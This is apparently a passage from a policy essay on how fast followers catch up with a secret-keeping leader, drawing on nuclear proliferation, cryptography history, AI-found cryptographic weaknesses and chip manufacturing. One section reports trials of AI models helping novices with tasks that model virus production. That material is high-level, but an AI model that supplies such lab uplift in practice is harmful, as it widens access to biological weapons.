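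David Dobson and David Pipkorn began designing a nuclear weapon in 1964. Robert Selden replaced Pipkorn partway through, so only two people worked on the design at a time. They had a library and computing time but no access to classified material. They completed the design by the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory concluded that it was credible and would probably have worked. However, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, ed., 1967), the official account, is still heavily redacted. Selden later joined the laboratory's own design group.

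The physicists had one advantage that a real Nth country would lack. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and Livermore's experts sent back the result it would have given. They never had to build the apparatus and work out why it failed, which is where Collins's laser builders got stuck. The answers also came from people who had spent years working with real weapons, and a correct answer to a well-chosen question can show that a line of work is worth pursuing, even if nobody intends it as a hint.

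The exercise also stopped at a paper design. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a state needs besides the will to have a bomb: fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test. Dobson and Selden supplied the physics, used Livermore's computers, and assumed most of the rest. They showed that secrecy about the basic design was no longer much of an obstacle, though it was probably never the main one.

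### Could the skill be lost?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that building a bomb takes not only physics and drawings but also tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people have not written down. Their first evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join, saying that once there was enough plutonium the rest would be "easy and obvious." Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought at first that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and much of their work was engineering that no one had expected to be difficult.

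MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers said that even their best computer programs only approximated a real explosion, and that they relied on judgment. People acquired that judgment, they said, by working beside experienced designers and by seeing their own predictions fail in tests. Livermore's early record supports this. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a bomb, and they chose to try something new. Their first test, in 1953, produced an explosion so weak that it left the test tower standing.

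Britain is the most telling case because it had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, as well as written information. They wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could duplicate the American bomb without repeating the work. In 1944 planners imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself. The scientists knew what the finished parts should be like, but often not how to make them. They also changed the design, partly because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon on board.

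If the skill is held by people, it can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if everyone stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for about two generations, a government that wanted them again would have to reinvent them. They call this "uninvention." Ritchie (2023) develops a related idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

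There are good objections to this argument, several of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise themselves. Apart from Livermore's failures, every program's first test up to the mid-1990s, when they were writing, seems to have succeeded, even in countries with no veterans of an earlier program. That would be surprising if apprenticeship were essential, although North Korea's first test, in 2006, was very weak and probably a partial failure. Many of the designers were arguing against a test ban, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of judgment, although the minority who favored a ban also thought judgment was important. Most had also worked on compact, highly refined weapons, and a crude bomb leaves far more room for error. Civilian nuclear power trains people in many of the same skills. People are also unlikely to forget that the bomb is possible, so anyone reinventing it would start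 out knowing that it can be built, which Stalin's government could not be sure of before Hiroshima.

This evidence suggests that missing tacit knowledge delays a well-funded state by years and multiplies the staff it needs, but does not stop it from building a weapon. Uninvention then means lengthening that delay, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that the delay in design might still be fairly short.

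### The same drawings in Pakistan, Iran and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in high-speed centrifuges. He went home at the end of 1975 with drawings and the names of suppliers, and led the building of Pakistan's enrichment plant. He had seen the technology in use, and Pakistan had other engineers, but the plant still took most of a decade. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven weapon design, but Pakistan apparently needed several more years to master one part of it. One American official, whom MacKenzie quotes, compared it to baking, where a recipe doesn't guarantee that the first attempt will come out right.

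From the late 1980s Khan and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Iran bought drawings and parts around 1987 and had about 3,000 centrifuges running by 2007, after two decades of work by a large technical staff. From 1997 Libya ordered complete centrifuges, parts for thousands more, training and, finally, documents on how to make a bomb. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, and that December Libya gave up the program. By then it had finished assembling one test group of nine centrifuges but had enriched no uranium in it. Inspectors reportedly found the bomb documents still in bags from an Islamabad tailor, and Libya told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had no one competent to evaluate them.

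The comparison with Iran is imperfect, because Libya had six years, its supplies arrived late and incomplete, and its government may not have been in much of a hurry. But the comparison fits the idea of absorptive capacity better than most of the business surveys do, since the buyers started with closely related designs from the same seller and got very different results.

Iraq failed to build a nuclear weapon despite having money, modern equipment and a much larger technical workforce than Libya. From the mid-1970s it collected the open literature and bought furnaces, presses, cameras and computer programs from Western companies. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that might have supplied Iraq with plutonium, which pushed Iraq toward the harder route of enriching uranium. When the Gulf War ended the program in 1991, Iraq had neither the material nor a final design. MacKenzie and Spinardi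 attribute much of this failure to a shortage of skilled people, who were harder to obtain than equipment.

### AI advice in place of an apprenticeship

Khan's network sold training along with the machines because drawings were not enough. An AI might provide some of that training, and if it did, skill would spread faster now than the history of the bomb suggests. The largest public test of whether AI can do this comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus. A randomly chosen half had only the internet. The others also had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without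 the usual safety filters. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

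The transcripts suggest that many of the novices failed because of poor plans rather than a lack of manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the conversations and notebooks for one task, part of which was pure planning. Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials, but 31 of them never used a plan that could have worked, often because the AI had given them bad advice. Of the 29 who did, 12 succeeded, which is 41 percent, compared with 20 percent of all sixty. People who got the plan right may also have been better at the practical work, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. But models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly written questions.

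Other evidence suggests that AI can help more. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one difficult procedure as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that models were better than PhD-level experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments, which is much of what an apprentice needs a master for. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean both basic bench skills, which take days or months to learn, and expert judgment about unfamiliar failures, which takes years. If they are right, an AI could remove much of the barrier without doing any physical work, because people can learn the bench skills by practicing.

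Automation can also shift the need for practical skill from a laboratory's users to the people who set it up and maintain it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai that carries out molecular biology experiments from requests in ordinary language. Its users need much less practical expertise, but people built and configured it, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Such a laboratory would have been of little use to Libya unless someone else kept it running.

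### What carries over to AI

Fissile material is the closest parallel to chips. Fuchs's description of the bomb did not give the Soviet Union any plutonium, just as learning a leading AI developer's training method does not give a rival computing power. In both cases a government can try to control the scarce material or hardware even after the ideas have spread. But civilian demand for plutonium was small, while companies sell AI chips in enormous numbers for ordinary business.

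The practical barrier is probably lower for AI. The British spent years learning to make parts that they already knew how to describe, whereas anyone with a copy of a training program and suitable computers can run it. A follower can also test an idea on a small model many times in a week, while every full test of a bomb used up scarce fissile material. Most of the work is done on computers, where an AI assistant can write the code, run it and read the error messages instead of explaining to a novice what to do. Very large training runs still require some tacit skill, and a developer that contains its system will keep the code as secret as the weights. Followers then have to work from published descriptions and finished products, much as later bomb programmes had to work from the Smyth Report.

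Nuclear weapons and AI differ most after a follower succeeds. Every additional bomb needs more fissile material, so scarcity still limits a nuclear state after its first test. A trained AI is a file that the follower can copy at almost no cost. If the follower publishes the weights, other people need only enough chips to run the system, far fewer than it took to train it.

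## Secret cryptography: published designs whose reasons were withheld

A government that wants banks and equipment makers to use a cipher has to publish it, but can withhold the reasons for its design. The United States did this in the 1970s with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and no outsider published the main reason for the design for about fifteen years. DES is therefore a test case for whether the developer of a contained AI could release a finished product for public use while keeping the knowledge behind it secret.

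### The tables in the Data Encryption Standard

IBM designed DES, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reviewed the design. The US National Bureau of Standards published the whole algorithm in March 1975 and made it a federal standard in 1977.

DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds. In each round, it expands half of the block to 48 bits, combines it with 48 bits from the key, and splits the result into eight groups of six bits. It then replaces each group with four bits from a separate 64-entry substitution table. The cipher's strength depends on these eight tables, because every other step only shuffles bits or adds them together, which an attacker could undo with simple algebra.

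Anyone could read the tables' entries, but IBM and the NSA did not explain them. In 1976 a Stanford group led by Martin Hellman reported that the tables were not random, and worried that the pattern might hide a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that only the NSA could use. Officials released a few of the rules but not the reason for them. One rule was that changing one input bit of a table must change at least two output bits.

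### Differential cryptanalysis

The reason came out in August 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel presented an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits. Adding the key flips the same bits in both messages of a pair, so their difference stays the same whatever the key is. The tables do change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. For any given input difference, a table has 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences. A perfectly even table would produce each output difference twice. If one occurs 16 times instead, the attacker can predict the output difference correctly half the time.

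The attacker chains likely differences from one round to the next to predict the difference near the end, then looks for pairs that fit the prediction. A correct guess at part of the last round's key agrees with those pairs more often than a wrong guess does, so the attacker can recover the key a piece at a time.

Small changes to the tables matter a great deal because the probabilities multiply. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found in DES survives two rounds about once in 234 attempts. An attack on the full cipher needs it to survive six times in a row, which happens about once in 234⁶, or 164 trillion, attempts. Their 1992 attack on the full cipher needed roughly 140 trillion chosen messages, about a million gigabytes, which made it impractical. But when Biham and Shamir replaced the tables with random ones, or just reordered the original tables, the cipher became much weaker, which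 suggested that someone had tuned the tables against this attack.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. One of the rules he disclosed allows no more than eight of the 32 pairs to produce the same difference. IBM had kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The NSA evidently understood the technique by then too, and may have known it for much longer.

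Outsiders discovered the method in 1990, 16 years after IBM did and about 15 years and 5 months after they could first study the tables, in March 1975. IBM gave its own explanation 20 years after its discovery, when the method had already been available to anyone interested for four years.

The tables did not change between 1975 and 1990, but more people became able to analyze them. Very few people outside government studied ciphers seriously in 1975, and by 1990 there were annual conferences on the subject. Later readers could also make a fair guess at what the designers had not known. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which DES resists much less well, so IBM had probably not prepared for it.

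It is less clear how much the tables helped Biham and Shamir. DES gave academics a reason to study ciphers and something to practice on. But differential cryptanalysis also works on FEAL, a 1987 Japanese cipher far more vulnerable to it than DES, so someone could have found the method without seeing DES.

### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, kept a larger discovery entirely secret. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, which usually meant sending it by a safe route. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ argued that this was unnecessary. The receiver could give out one key for encrypting messages and keep a different one for reading them, an arrangement now called public-key cryptography. Ellis took the idea partly from a wartime American report on an impractical telephone-scrambling scheme, in which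 the receiver adds noise to the line and later subtracts it. From this he saw that a receiver could take part in the encryption.

Ellis could not find a mathematical function that would make his idea work. Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist new to GCHQ, found one in November 1973, based on the difficulty of breaking a large number into its prime factors. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Outsiders then rediscovered all of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and the key exchange in November 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published a system like Cocks's in 1977.

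| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap | Secret work disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | August 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | December 1997 |
| Encryption using prime factors | November 1973 | August 1977 | 3 years 9 months | December 1997 |
| Key exchange over an open line | 1974 | November 1976 | 2 to 3 years | December 1997 |

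As far as anyone knows, Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group learned nothing from GCHQ and rediscovered its results independently, so the gaps in the last three rows estimate *U*, the time a follower needs without the leader's outputs. All three are much shorter than the gap for DES, even though outsiders had the finished DES design to study. The likely reason is greater demand outside government. Computer networks were making key exchange an obvious problem, and the mathematics was in textbooks, while differential cryptanalysis was mainly useful to people who broke ciphers, most of whom worked for governments.

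Publishing the question also seems to have helped. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's paper to Cocks's solution. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, responding to Diffie and Hellman's paper, had a solution by April 1977, about five months after the paper appeared. Any mathematician who read the journal could try the problem, while GCHQ had few people it could ask.

A developer can reduce leakage by releasing less, or by releasing a design without the reasons for it, but neither helps prevent rediscovery. If several AI companies are looking for the same training method, the first to find it may lose its advantage within a few years even if it sells nothing.

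These gaps probably make secrecy look weaker than it is. We know about the discoveries at IBM and GCHQ because the people involved talked about them after outsiders had caught up. An agency has little reason to announce a discovery that nobody else has matched, and the table cannot include such discoveries. The 16 years may also have been enough for the NSA's purposes. In the terms used for the lag, *A* was long, and nobody outside the agency can say what *N* was.

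### Claude and the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI recovered a detail of an NSA design that people had failed to explain for 25 years. The design was a set of elliptic curves that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, adopted in 2000. An elliptic curve is an equation whose points a computer can easily combine, but working backward from the result is extremely hard. Websites and messaging services use such curves for signatures and keys.

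Someone who knew of a rare kind of weak curve could choose one on purpose. To guard against this, the designers ran a starting number, called a seed, through a function that scrambles it unpredictably, and built the curve from the result. But a dishonest designer could still try seeds until one gave a weak curve, and the NSA had supplied its seeds without explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made them by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." Solinas died in early 2023. That year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered a prize for the original phrases, and nobody found any.

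There were no phrases. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, without mentioning the joke, and that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes the steps. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the ordinary random number generators that came with programming tools in the 1990s. These compute each number from the one before by a fixed formula, so their output has patterns. Claude wrote a program to look for them and found that in some seeds every 32-bit stretch began with a zero. That would happen by chance about once in 5,810 cases, and it matched a generator that returns only 31 bits at a time. For other seeds, Claude used a standard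 algorithm to reconstruct the generator's hidden state. The formula also runs backward, so Claude could then step back to each starting value, which was a clock time between May 1997 and April 1998.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked this by writing a separate program. If the generator is started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and produces twenty bytes at a time, the 1,842nd group is the published seed of P-256, the most widely used of the curves. A 160-bit match is not a coincidence, so the origin of the seeds is nearly certain.

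The result also leaves very little room for a planted weakness. Valsorda describes a technique, proposed by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, that would have needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. If the NSA could pick any second in a two-year period (about 63 million, or about 2²⁶) and any of the first sixteen usable seeds after it, it had about 2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰ choices, or 30 bits.

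### What a stronger reader can and cannot recover

Claude did not recover everything. The NSA's program skipped about half of the seeds that would have worked, including the 876th in the run that produced P-256, and neither Anthropic nor Valsorda knows why. Owen lists other gaps, including one seed from another family of curves and the origin of most of the fixed starting points that go with the curves.

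It is also debatable how much of the success came from Claude's ability. Claude was not misled by the false memory that had misled earlier searchers, some of them at Anthropic. Someone who had guessed the right generator could have tested every second of 1997 and 1998 in about nine trillion very simple steps, which would take a modern computer a few hours. Nobody had bothered to test this dull guess. Still, an AI that can test one dull guess after another with little effort is in practice a stronger reader, even if each step is within human ability.

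Nobody was guarding this secret, either. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, says that two NSA engineers generated the seeds and that nobody could later remember how. If they took the numbers from a physical source of noise, the seeds would hold no trace of their origin. The DES tables, by contrast, had to resist a particular attack, so the designers' knowledge had to affect the entries. A developer can therefore remove the traces of how it made something more easily than the traces of what makes it work.

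Mathematics can also protect a secret after a design is published. In 2006 NIST standardized a random number generator called Dual EC DRBG, which used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them and used it to predict all later output. Outsiders found the possible backdoor in about a year, but they couldn't compute the secret number, because that would require solving the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic-curve cryptography secure.

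More skilled readers can also weaken this kind of protection. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Both designs were public, and Claude helped find weaknesses that their designers had missed.

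### A weakness found twice in 2026

Wherever the seeds came from, the curves could still have had a weakness that the NSA had not planted. In October Valsorda recommended the NIST curves over their main rival. Less than seven weeks later, on December 2, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. The agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies but gave no details. Officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

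The advisory was itself an output published without its reasons, and readers began trying to infer them the same day. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noted that the NSA wanted operators to look for nearly every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA, the MIT group's system. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA.

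On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), The New York Times then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the weakness was in elliptic curves, that Anthropic had found it in October, and that OpenAI had largely reproduced the result in November.

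If those dates are right, the gap was a month or two, compared with years for the GCHQ discoveries. Some AI proofs in mathematics have arrived even closer together. But OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the strongest developers, so this gap is a poor guide to how quickly others would follow. It is also unclear whether OpenAI knew that Anthropic had found something. If it did, part of its speed came from knowing there was something to find.

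Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, expects a Chinese model to find the same results within months to a year. Wang also suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness since 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms. Both are one blogger's guesses. But anyone who wants to repeat the discovery now knows that there is something to find and has a fair idea where to look. The NSA could hardly have avoided giving that hint, because operators can't replace a weak algorithm until someone tells them which one it is.

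## Chips: who can copy a design and who can manufacture it

Anyone with a computer could use DES once the US government had published it, but a chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip. Only three companies, TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel, make the most advanced processors. If a contained AI designs a better chip, followers might learn something from the design, but they could make the chip only if they had a suitable factory or could hire one. They could also buy the finished chip.

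### Bell Labs and the transistor

Copying was much easier when the industry began, partly because Bell Labs, its leader, encouraged it. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built the first transistor in December 1947 and announced it the following summer. A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current, and a large AI chip now contains more than a hundred billion of them. In April 1952, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, over 100 people from 40 companies came to Bell Labs for a nine-day course and toured a transistor factory. Each company had paid a $25,000 license fee. Fourteen of the companies were foreign, according to Bell Labs' own history, quoted in EEJournal. An engineer who attended an earlier course in 1951 recalled, in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, that Bell shared its "deepest secrets" about processing only with licensees.

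Bell was generous partly because the government had sued in 1949 to break up the company, and managers did not want to draw attention to its power by charging high prices. Its engineers also expected to benefit from other people's improvements. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) compares how often later patents cited the transistor patents with how often they cited similar patents from other companies. Citations of the transistor patents jumped after 1952, especially from other fields of technology. The companies that attended the courses responded most strongly relative to their earlier patenting, but most of the additional inventions came from people who had not attended. A later cut in royalties made no further difference.

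The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free, which was 1.3 percent of all patents in force in the United States. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimate that other companies' citations of these patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations, over the next five years. The increase was 32 percent for start-ups and individual inventors, and only about 6 percent for large, old companies. There was no increase in telecommunications equipment, where rivals had few customers to sell to because the main buyers were Bell's own operating companies, which bought from Bell's own factory.

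Firms abroad followed quickly. Sony, then a small Japanese company, took a license in 1953, sold its first transistor radio in 1955, and by 1957 had released a pocket model that sold more than 1.5 million. The economist John Tilton later found that British, French, German and Japanese firms typically began making new semiconductor devices two to three years after the first American producer. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, built their own transistor in 1948, apparently before they had heard of Bell's. This suggests that *U*, the unaided time, may have been only months for a few skilled groups.

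In licensing the transistor, Bell did nearly as much as a leader could to help its followers. It taught licensees the practical skills as well as selling them the rights, and making an early transistor took only modest equipment. The patent studies also count inventions that merely used transistors, such as hearing aids, so they overstate how many firms learned to make transistors.

### From a design to a working chip

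Engineers first use a specialized programming language to describe what a chip should do, and test the description in simulation. Software converts the description into a netlist, a list of basic circuit elements and the connections between them. Engineers then use more software to place each element and route the wires. The resulting file contains the geometric shapes for each layer of the chip. The factory uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer.

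The factory builds the chip on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light through or off a mask to print a pattern, etches the pattern into the material beneath, adds new material, and repeats this for dozens of layers. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and roughly three months. The factory then tests the wafer, cuts it into pieces called dies, and packages the good ones. In an AI chip, the package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

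A design file made for one factory's process will not work in another. Each manufacturer gives its customers a set of rules and models for its own process, and a company that changes manufacturers has to redo much of the layout. The best design also depends on how many defects the factory's process leaves. If a process leaves *D* fatal defects per square centimeter, the share of dies of area *A*<sub>d</sub> that work is roughly e^(−*D* × *A*<sub>d</sub>). For a die of 6.65 square centimeters, that share is about 51 percent at a hypothetical rate of 0.1 defects per square centimeter and 14 percent at 0.3. At the higher rate, shrinking the die to 4 square centimeters raises the share to 30 percent.

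Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, seems to have made this trade. The research group Epoch AI reports that Huawei reduced its processor dies from about 6.65 square centimeters in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to about 4 in the Ascend 950 of 2026. This is probably because TSMC reportedly made many of the older dies, while the new chip depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with a less mature process. Huawei would have had to change even a perfect copy of an American design to suit SMIC's process.

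### What a buyer can learn by opening a chip

Anyone who buys a chip can take it apart. An analyst dissolves the packaging, grinds or etches away one layer at a time, photographs each layer with a microscope and traces the circuit from the pictures. In 1975, about a year after Intel released its 8080 processor, the American company AMD began selling a copy made from a circuit that engineers had traced this way. The 8080 had only about 6,000 transistors, though, and AMD already had a factory that could make such chips. Soviet factories copied Western processors for years, but by the time they could make one in quantity, its designers had usually moved on to a newer one.

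Specialist firms still reverse-engineer modern chips, though usually only selected areas because a whole chip is so large. They can learn how the designer arranged the memory and arithmetic units, how small the transistors are, and who made the parts. When analysts opened the Ascend 910C, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. This helped people enforce export controls, but it would not have helped anyone make the parts.

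The pictures leave out most of what a manufacturer needs. A slice through a transistor shows each layer's thickness and composition, but not the gases, temperatures and timing used to make it, or the many small adjustments that raised the share of working dies. Someone working only from pictures also has no one to ask when something fails, whereas Collins's laser builders could ask why their lead was too long. Nor does having the chip provide the tests its designers used to find mistakes, or the software that makes it worth buying. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese AI chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

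### Why extreme-ultraviolet lithography is hard to copy

Lithography, the printing step, has been the hardest part of chip manufacturing for China to reproduce. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light, so they have to expose a layer several times to print very fine patterns, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. They cost about $250 million each, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

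To make the light, an EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) is left after ten reflections. The source therefore has to be very powerful, and the mirrors, which the German company Zeiss takes months to make, have to be almost perfectly smooth. The principles are in textbooks, but building a machine that works all day is much harder than learning them.

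Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it, some under false names, and people close to the project said that copying ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The laboratory also used parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Japan. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while a camera films each desk, which looks like an attempt to record practical skills so that others can learn them. But the prototype was many times larger than ASML's machine, its optics were much worse, and it had not made a working chip.

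ASML took about 18 years to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, though people on the project think 2030 is more realistic. That would be three to five years after the prototype, or 17 to 28 percent of ASML's time, well below Mansfield's average of 70 percent for imitators. But the comparison understates how long the project would need to match ASML, because making a few working chips on a prototype requires much less than building a machine that a factory can rely on.

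The news from 2026 makes the later dates look more likely. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said used 90 percent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. Its power is at most about 6 percent of that of the sources in ASML's production machines, which have used 250 watts or more. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed, also in October,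 that China was developing EUV lithography.

China is further along with DUV. According to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, a state-owned company began producing an advanced type of DUV machine in July and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five planned for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year, although Chinese firms do much better in etching and in depositing material. China has also been able to buy many DUV machines from ASML, so it had years to study and use them before making its own.

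### What AlphaChip produced and who could use it

AI has so far contributed more to designing chips than to making them. The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system for floorplanning, or deciding where the large blocks of a circuit should go. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues described it in *Nature* in June 2021. AlphaChip starts from a netlist written by engineers. A neural network places the large components, mostly blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid, and a conventional program fills in the small logic cells around them. The system scores each layout by estimating its total wire length and how crowded its wires and components are. Over many attempts, the network learns to place components in ways that improve the score. The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who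 could take months.

AlphaChip therefore outputs a set of positions. It does not invent the processor or specify how to manufacture it. Google used the layouts in several generations of its TPU, the chip it uses to train its own AI models. Google reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, where it shortened the wires by about 6 percent compared with the human layouts. Google published the method and, in January 2022, much of the code. It released a trained network in 2024 but has kept the TPU designs secret.

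Outsiders had trouble getting the same results. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had written an admiring commentary for *Nature* in 2021. In 2023 his group reconstructed the missing parts of the code, tested it on public circuits, and found that older methods often matched or beat the new one. One of these was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and gradually accepts fewer of the changes that make it worse. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had worked at Google, published further criticism. After investigating, *Nature* published an addendum in 2024 and let the paper stand.

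Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that Kahng's test was unfair. They said the San Diego group had not first trained the network on other chips, had used much less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested it on circuits for older manufacturing processes. These are serious objections, since the system is supposed to improve with experience. Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, because a bad one could ruin a very expensive chip. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best alternative, and outsiders cannot test that claim on Google's private designs.

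Followers would get little help whichever side is right. If the critics are right, followers already had an equally good method. If Google is right, an expert group with the paper and the code failed to reproduce the benefit because it lacked the earlier designs and the computing power. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek adapted AlphaChip for its own products, but it has many engineers, its own designs and access to TSMC.

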